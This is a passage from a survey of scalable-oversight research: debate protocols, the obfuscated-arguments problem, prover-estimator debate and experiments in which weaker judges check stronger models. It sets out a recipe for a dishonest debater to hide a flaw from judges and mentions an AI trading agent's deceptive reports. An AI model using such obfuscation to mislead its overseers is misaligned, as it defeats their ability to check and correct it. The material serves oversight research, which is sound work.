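Irving and colleagues support the claim with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a trillion. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, and after about 40 splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

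"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, given perfect play and a judge who can do only quick calculations. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks finished answers is limited to the class NP, which is believed to be much less powerful.

But Bob must know which half is wrong, and for a large enough range he could find out only through an enormous calculation. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not cover the case where Bob is sure the total is wrong but cannot tell which half is.

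### Debates about physics

People ran into this difficulty when they tried debate themselves. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with human experts standing in for the AI systems. They used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

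Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore introduced a fixed format:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
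4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

The judge could read earlier rounds for context but was instructed to focus on the last one. Debaters could shift the meaning of their earlier statements, so the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater from the time of the original statement. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

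In this format, if a debater could not show a flaw in an argument, the team assumed the argument was correct. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a very large argument that was wrong somewhere, as long as the opponent did not know where.

### How to hide a flaw from both debaters

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on further experiments, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion through many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

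Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for a dishonest debater. He picks a subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right, has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. He argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends each point in the same way.

Their example in formal logic also works for a dam. Suppose both debaters know that the dam is unsafe, but neither knows whether the clay beneath it is more than ten metres deep, and both think the chance is 50%. The dishonest debater claims:

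1. The clay is more than ten metres deep.
2. If the clay is more than ten metres deep, the dam is safe.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the clay is deep, the second claim is false, and if it is shallow, the first claim is false. So exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be false. The dishonest debater can split both claims again using other facts that nobody knows, which gives him four claims, each 75% likely to be true. After ten rounds of splitting, he has 1,024 claims. Only one is false, so each is 99.9% likely to be true.

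A judge who examines any one of these claims will almost certainly find it correct. If she asks the honest debater where the mistake is, he can only say that each claim has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

Although arguments in ordinary language are less tidy, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments that they could not tell from honest ones for every physics question they were studying. They considered two signs that might expose an obfuscated argument. It does not follow the reasoning that led anyone to the answer, and it is long and needs nearly every step to be right. But honest arguments often had both features. An expert may reach the answer by intuition built on many earlier problems, then have to write a much longer argument that a layperson can follow.

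In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the tree already contained about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They had also chosen judges who got at least one easy physics problem wrong, to make sure the questions were hard for the judges.

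### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use the number RSA-2048 to show how someone can be certain that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. This 617-digit number is the product of two large primes that its makers kept secret. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, then 2^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 cannot be prime. This calculation doesn't produce the factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this kind work on enormous numbers, but there is no known fast method for factoring a number like RSA-2048.

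The honest debater runs such a test, which shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, and defends it in two steps:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as not prime.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and answers with two steps of his own:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true. Taken literally, this first split lets the honest debater identify a false claim wherever X falls, because one of the secret primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it. The dishonest debater can fix this by splitting only the numbers up to the square root, since any number that is not prime has a prime factor in that range. Exactly one of his two claims is then false. If the honest debater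 could always tell which, he could choose the false claim at each split, reach the smaller prime in about a thousand splits, and so factor RSA-2048.

After 20 such splits, the dishonest debater has about a million claims of the form "there is no prime factor in this range". All but one are true. The honest debater can only reply that his test shows the number has factors, so one of the claims must be false, but he doesn't know which.

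The dishonest debater can give the same reply. He says that he doesn't know which step of the honest proof is wrong but that one must be, because his own argument shows that the number has no factors. However far the two sides expand their arguments, the judge ends up with a claim that one debater calls certain and the other calls very probably true. The claim is always true if it comes from the honest argument and almost always true if it comes from the dishonest one.

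Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence for it, while failing to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. Judges could also learn to refuse arguments that amount to a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano worry about arguments without such an obvious difference, and note that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

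### An objection that both sides can make

"This conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong" is a holistic veto with a good reason behind it. The honest debater is right to say it about RSA-2048, but the judge hears the same words from a dishonest debater attacking a long, correct argument.

Suppose half the long arguments a judge sees are honest and half are obfuscated. Each has 1,000 steps, and each obfuscated one contains a single false step. The judge checks ten steps at random and always recognises a false step when she sees it. If she accepts every argument that passes, she rejects 1% of the obfuscated arguments and none of the honest ones, and only 50.3% of the arguments she accepts are honest. To raise this to 90%, she would have to check about 890 steps of each argument.

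If she instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that some step must be wrong, she rejects all the obfuscated arguments and all the honest ones. Her detection rate and false rejection rate are both 100%, so her veto is useless, and she discards the long arguments that debate was supposed to make usable.

The judge could decide by her own opinion of the conclusion. Her decision would then be only as reliable as that opinion, so she would have the same problem as the accountant with the dam report.

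The judge has a better option if the honest debater can persuade her that his opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or he may know it only from experience with many similar problems, which he cannot pass on to the judge in a debate.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness, as a reply in the discussion of *Debate update* explains. Someone may split a question into subquestions that the model does not know how to answer. People cannot always distinguish the resulting tree, which has a wrong answer at the top, from a sound tree with a right answer unless they unpack the entire tree.

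### Which arguments can still be trusted

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose a flaw. This is true of arguments short enough to check almost completely and of robust arguments, which are correct unless many of their steps are wrong. If an argument with 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are false, 22 random checks have about a 90% chance of finding a false one. If only one step is false, the same chance requires 900 checks.

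The researchers had hoped that questioning copies of a debater would extend debate beyond the complexity class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. They think that with debaters of limited computing power, debate reaches only MA, in which one party writes out a complete proof and a checker with access to random numbers reads it. Anyone who can check that many steps can skip the debate. Both sides could instead write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for flaws.

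They think many important decisions have no argument of either trustworthy kind. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they can much less often write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes a debate in which one debater must write out the full argument, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. The side defending the correct answer then has the advantage, even with limited computing time. But an argument in steps that a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even if an AI system reached its answer quickly.

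*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, explores a way to shorten these arguments again. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently gives a wrong answer, he can prove it wrong, which shows that she cannot answer the questions her argument depends on. For this to work, Bob must build problems whose answers he knows and that Alice cannot tell from the real ones. The post also describes problems, based on cryptographic hash functions, for which this is too hard.

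### An opponent who only estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes Bob's duty to find the false step. Alice, now called the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

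Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice objects that one of these figures is too low, nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, the difference between 100% and Bob's 90%. One time in ten the subclaim is false and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Bob has rejected her conclusion without saying where the flaw is, and Alice can't gain from his ignorance because she doesn't know either.

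Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to someone reviewing a large piece of software. The reviewer may be unable to find the bugs but can often tell where they are likely to be, and can ask for tests that show the program working.

### The payoffs, round by round

The rules below come from a July 2026 revision of the paper. In these rules, the depth d is the number of times Alice splits a claim, and ρ (rho) is a limit on how fragile her argument may be.

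1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d + 1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She also lists subclaims that would settle the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This allows him to express the view that exactly one of them is false.
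4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the logic of the argument turns it into a yes or a no for the current claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction. On average, this pays her only for inconsistencies between Bob's old and new estimates.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob is held to the probability that he has just implied for it.
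6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last.

To see why Bob should not lie, suppose Alice correctly answers yes, ρ is 4, and there is one split followed by a human judgement. Bob says the probability of yes is 30%. This lowers Alice's first payment from 1/16 to an average of about 0.02, which saves him about 0.04. Alice says that 30% is too low and lists true subclaims. If Bob then gives probabilities that make her claim 95% likely, he loses a quarter of the 65-point difference, or about 0.16, in the consistency check. If he sticks to 30%, the limit on fragility requires him to give at least one true subclaim a probability of 82.5% or less. Alice picks that subclaim, the judge confirms it, and Bob loses at least 0.175. Both losses are larger than the 0.04 he saved.

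### When small doubts sink a conclusion

A condition called ρ-stability limits how fragile the argument can be. Suppose Bob doubts the right answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its chance of then reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, every way of combining the doubts, and every claim the debate might reach.

Two arguments conclude that the dam would survive a certain flood. The first uses three separate studies, which all correctly find that it would, and any two of them are enough to establish the conclusion. Bob gives each study a 10% chance of being wrong. He can lower the conclusion's probability the most by assuming that errors always come in pairs, which gives a 15% chance that two studies are wrong. The conclusion is still 85% likely, and ρ is 1.5.

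In the second argument, the dam survives only if the flood estimate, the spillway calculation and the survey of the foundations are all correct. Bob again gives each a 10% chance of being wrong, but now he does the most damage by supposing that no two errors occur together. The chance that something is wrong is then 30%, and ρ is 3. With 100 necessary steps, he can give each a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be false.

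| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Largest fall if Bob doubts each part by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three correct studies | 1.5 | 1.5 points |
| A majority of published studies, when two-thirds support it | 4 | 4 points |
| All of three steps | 3 | 3 points |
| All of 100 steps | 100 | 100 points |

The second row is an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues about whether most studies find that a drug works. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Bob can choose that quarter at random, so he can overturn the conclusion while giving each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong.

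The last row shows why a long proof remains a problem. If a 100-step argument is obfuscated, Bob is right to call each step 99% likely to be correct and the conclusion false. He can say the same about a correct 100-step proof, and whichever step Alice challenges, his estimate for it is off by only one percentage point.

Splitting a long proof in stages does not by itself avoid the need for many debates. Suppose Alice splits her claim into three parts and keeps splitting each part into three, for ten levels, which gives 59,049 claims at the bottom. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gives a useful signal, where d is the number of levels and ρ depends on how many of its parts each claim needs. If every claim needs all three parts, ρ is 3 and training needs about 3^10 = 59,049 debates, one for every claim at the bottom. If agreement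 between any two of the three parts is enough, ρ is 1.5 and training needs about 1.5^10, or 58.

### What Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove

One of the two guarantees protects correct answers. If Alice can correctly answer every question in her own decomposition, and the decomposition is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d + 1) on average by being honest, however much computing power Bob has.

The other guarantee limits what Alice can earn from wrong answers. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d + 1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she earns at most about 90% of what she would have earned by answering honestly. This guarantee does not require a stable argument, so instability can make the scheme lose a right answer, but it does not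 let Alice profit from a wrong one.

Together these imply that Alice answers almost all questions correctly if she commits to her best strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. The proof needs this order because it builds Bob's strategy from Alice's. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. Constructing him by the proof's method would require the right answers in advance, so training would have to discover such a strategy another way. The bound on the computing power he needs also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to assign a probability to every combination. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about 69 billion for twelve. Alice may want to present many independent pieces of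 evidence to make her argument stable, but the guarantee means little unless she offers only a few at a time.

Bob must also be able to use all of Alice's abilities, as a copy of the same model could. Irving said in a discussion of the method that the result would not hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model. The guarantees cover average payoffs, not every individual verdict. They also assume that the human judgements at the bottom are correct, so dealing with judges' systematic biases is left to other proposals.

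The main theorem has already needed one correction. The original version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given that others are true, and this led to an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined the 2026 revision as coauthors.

### Rejecting fragile arguments instead of surprising ones

In prover-estimator debate, a judge who finds the conclusion implausible cannot reject it on that basis, because she rules only on a small claim at the end. Bob, the estimator, can still reject an argument without naming a faulty step. But he has to express his doubt as probabilities for the subclaims, and he is penalized if Alice, the prover, can show that one of them is inaccurate.

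This changes which correct answers the scheme is likely to reject. The water authority's director was most likely to reject conclusions that surprised her. Bob can most easily defeat arguments that need every part to be right, surprising or not. The dam report's one-in-five estimate depended on five factors, so Bob could reject it by doubting each by 20%, even if the director found the figure believable. Alice could defend an alarming conclusion against a sceptical Bob if she had several separate lines of evidence for it and could answer questions about each.

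A long, correct argument that needs every step still loses, just as it does when the judge accepts "some step must be wrong" as an objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because their protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones when the decomposition is unstable. They also think it is right to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. But Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and since unstable ones lose on average, training should push her to look for a stable one.

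### Do real questions have stable arguments?

*Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the original paper, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They reported a proof that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but the 2026 revision of the paper does not include it. Even with such a proof, someone would have to establish that the evidence was independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could do so accurately. Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers would look like a stable argument to anyone who did not notice their shared assumption.

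Elizabeth Barnes, who wrote *Debate update* with Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on the summary, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. She argued that people could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She said the new protocol did not solve the examples from her original post. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not seen the problem this way, and that the result should matter more to them.

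One of Barnes's two broad reasons for hope is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, or debaters who know something might usually have a short and stable argument for it. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also found counterexamples easy to give, such as Christiano's case of a model that learns to translate without seeing translated texts. The model may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give any compact argument for the translation that a person could follow.

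Her other hope is for a protocol that can detect when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so the honest proof about RSA-2048 would pass such a test, while the search for factors would fail it. The protocol could then accept some long arguments that depend on every step, which prover-estimator debate cannot do efficiently.

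Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant questions fall into one of these two groups. Pfau proposed testing a kind of question that may fall into neither. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge has to decide, without seeing the proof, whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

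### An attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate and describe their work as the first full empirical test of it. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model served as the prover and the estimator, and larger commercial models judged the claims at the bottom of the decomposition. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with three- and eight-billion-parameter models.

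Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. That prover's behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

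Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not just to scale. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because they tested nothing larger than eight billion parameters and list small models, shallow debates and incoherent subclaims among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator to match the judges' verdicts instead of training it on the theory's payoffs. The failure does suggest that models need to be able to split a claim sensibly and give informative probabilities before these incentives can have any effect.

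The debates contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol works against obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou plan such a test, with deep debates and planted errors, as the last step of a longer programme that would first train the estimator on well-formed subclaims. Irving complained in 2025 that most experiments since the original debate paper had been too small or too weak to detect the problem.

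## Experiments in which a weaker judge may overrule a stronger model

Most experiments on weak judges test ways of helping a judge evaluate a stronger model's answer, not a veto over an answer assembled from parts. The judge, who is a person or a weaker model, sees the answer, gets some help and gives a final verdict. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. The results therefore show how often judges correct wrong answers and how often they overturn right ones, but not how they would treat a decomposed answer.

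### Judges who know something the model does not

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and suspect that skilled questioning of the model was not the main reason for the improvement.

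On factual exam questions, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those whose final answer was wrong had sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise copied the model. This evidence is indirect, because a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. On questions about a text, the number of messages made no difference.

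Copying the model by default can look like good oversight. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions for certain and copies the model on the rest. If the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions, the person's final answers are right 76% of the time. The person detects 20% of the model's wrong answers and never rejects a right one, without evaluating any arguments. But if the model is right 95% of the time, the same knowledge raises accuracy by only one percentage point.

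### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, spending about seven minutes on a question. They made a guess, talked to an early version of GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

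In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the research without AI assistance.

| What people had | Model alone | People alone | Together |
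|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation with the model | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| Arguments for both answers, then a conversation | 75% | 55% | 73% |
| The model's answer and online research | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| The same, with a list of things to look up | 75% | 73% | 73% |

None of these groups did better than the model. Participants in the first experiment were right on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model was wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. The ratio of the two rates is 2.1, but when a model is right 75% of the time, replacing its answers improves accuracy only if the ratio exceeds 3. If participants had withheld the answers they rejected instead of replacing them, about 80% of the accepted answers would have been right, and 23% of the questions would have gone unanswered.

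The detection rate also overstates these judges' ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant entered the opposite of what they meant, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would probably fail against a model that deceived competently or held a consistent false belief.

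Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is still more promising than the result for the list of things to look up, which did not help on those questions. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

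### Research that makes a wrong answer more convincing

In the second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. A participant who confirms one claim in the answer may trust the whole answer more, even if the mistake is in a different claim.

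Someone who weighs the evidence properly may become more confident in a particular wrong answer after research, but their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall. Suppose that a wrong answer contains ten claims, one of them false, and that every claim in a right answer is true. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer, then checks five claims at random and finds them all true, should become 86% confident. But they would find the false claim in half of the wrong answers and reject those. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have been misreading the evidence, overlooking it or finding misleading sources.

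Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but these participants also became more confident in wrong answers. The researchers warn that the same could happen to a judge who never sees the model's answer but can guess it. For example, if a powerful model is likely to claim that it is trustworthy, the person assessing it may start out half believing that.

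The overall accuracy is not enough to work out how often people in this experiment overruled GPT-4. They would be right 74% of the time if they rejected 26% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, or if they rejected 56% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The test for replacement has the same result in both cases, because overruling lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but people who rejected only 26% of the wrong answers would be far less useful for finding errors.

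The ten people who researched without AI were right 73% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to estimate the average well, but the result suggests another way to use such judges. They could answer first, and someone else could compare their answers with the model's. If their errors were unrelated to GPT-4's, 89% of the answers on which they agreed would be right, or about 81% if the errors overlapped as much as people's and models' errors did in the data of Shi and colleagues. Both figures are higher than GPT-4's 75% alone, but the authority using this scheme would have to leave open the questions on which the answers differed, about a quarter to two-fifths of the total.

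### A critic whose claims the judge can check

Researchers have also tried giving the judge a critic, with mixed results in older work. McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code. It improved individual people's performance, but according to Shi and colleagues, people working with it did no better than the model alone. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge a model that argued for its own preferred answer. Adding an opponent made the judges more accurate when that answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent gain overall.

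Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. A stronger model solved each problem and defended its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, using either the defence alone or the defence and a critic's arguments. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so it never had to argue against its own assessment.

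The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. A judge that approved every program by the larger Qwen model would be correct about 74% of the time but would score 42 out of 100.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solved by stronger model | Solved by judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
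| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Grids | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes were not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic raised the judge's detection rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. If 263 of 1,000 programs are wrong, the judge rejects 19 to 26 more of them with the critic's help. These changes alone don't show whether the judge's rejections are worth having, because that depends on the two rates themselves.

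The judge's rejections also come without a replacement. If Gemini 3 Flash had to submit its own solution to every puzzle on which it rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's, it would usually be wrong. If it had a 12.5% chance of solving each of these puzzles, it would have to reject wrong grids about 12 times as often as right ones before its replacements raised accuracy. The same judge could still help decide which answers to reward in training, where a rejected answer gets no reward and needs no replacement.

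Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no difference.

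A critic of a program can give an input on which the program fails. The judge can then work through that one input without knowing how to write the program. On the grid puzzles, the critic can point to an inconsistency in the proposed solution. A critic could help the director of the water authority in the same way by showing her that a table of flood levels came from another river, but not by only telling her that the report was wrong.

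Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. They also chose tasks whose answers a computer can check, and critics may find it harder to produce such definite evidence about a dam or an economic policy.

### When people improve on a model and when they do not

Shi and colleagues' data on 3,957 items provide enough detail to apply the test for replacement. Besides working unaided or through Gemini's subanswers, raters could choose from up to three candidate answers by Sonnet. Sonnet gave a short reason for each, and the raters saw the candidates in random order. The table compares the raters' most common answer with that of the model that assisted them, or could have:

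| How people worked | Model alone | People's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 23.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 65.3% | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| With Gemini's subanswers | 63.4% | 64.5% | 21.8% | 10.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

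Only the people who worked through Gemini's subanswers did better than the model they were overruling. They corrected fewer of its errors than unaided people did, but changed only half as many of its right answers to wrong ones. If every item had only two possible answers and rejected answers were withheld, however, the unaided people would be the better judges, because about 68% of the answers they accepted would be right, compared with 66% for people using the subanswers. But they would also withhold 27% of the answers instead of 15%.

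The gain of 1.1 points is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues collected each condition separately and could not show that they had assigned people at random. On some factual questions, the version of Gemini in the comparison could search the web, while the version that helped people could not.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one set of items, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Where the task named particular objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, but they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly allowed. Sonnet correctly refused two tasks that people would have allowed. Giving people a veto that could only block tasks would therefore have improved on Sonnet's decisions, unless blocking a safe task is more than about three times as bad as allowing an unsafe one.

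The opposite kind of veto, letting people clear reports that Sonnet had flagged, would have worked better when the raters judged reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive, and people cleared all of them, though they also missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught. Letting people flag reports that Sonnet had cleared would not have helped, because they caught no deception that it had missed.

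Sometimes the model's answer shows when to overrule it. One set of questions about different cultures asked whether each of several statements was true, and usually exactly one was. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements in which one side was right. When it marked exactly one, they were right in only 20 of 153. A judge could use this pattern without knowing anything about the culture. But Shi and colleagues found all three patterns by searching their results, so someone would have to test them on new items before relying on them.

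General rules for choosing between the person and the model achieved much less. One rule compared agreement among three unaided people with agreement among five answers by Sonnet, then picked the more consistent answer. On 3,163 items set aside for testing, it raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have reached 79.1%. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and measures of confidence, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

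### Judging the whole answer or its parts

The raters who used Gemini's subanswers also come closest to a test of judging in parts, since unaided raters dealt with each question as a whole. On the items set aside for testing, the results varied widely:

| Task | Gemini alone | People unaided | People with subanswers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to treat groups of people differently, in law or medicine | 72.4% | 37.9% | 72.4% |
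| Reasoning puzzles | 47.1% | 39.9% | 48.3% |
| Whether a robot should refuse a task | 83.6% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Whether an AI system's message is deceptive | 42.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| Factual questions that need a search | 89.2% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Splitting the question is only one possible reason for these differences, because people with subanswers also saw much of Gemini's assessment. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subanswers. The 34-point gain in the first row brought people exactly to Gemini's own accuracy, which suggests that they mostly followed Gemini, although that row covers only 58 items.

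Subquestions can also lead a judge to a conclusion. In one case, raters had to choose which of two replies a user had preferred. Three unaided raters chose the right one. Gemini then asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and answered both subquestions with the other reply. The record looked like a careful series of steps, but each step repeated the same opinion. All three raters who saw it chose the wrong reply.

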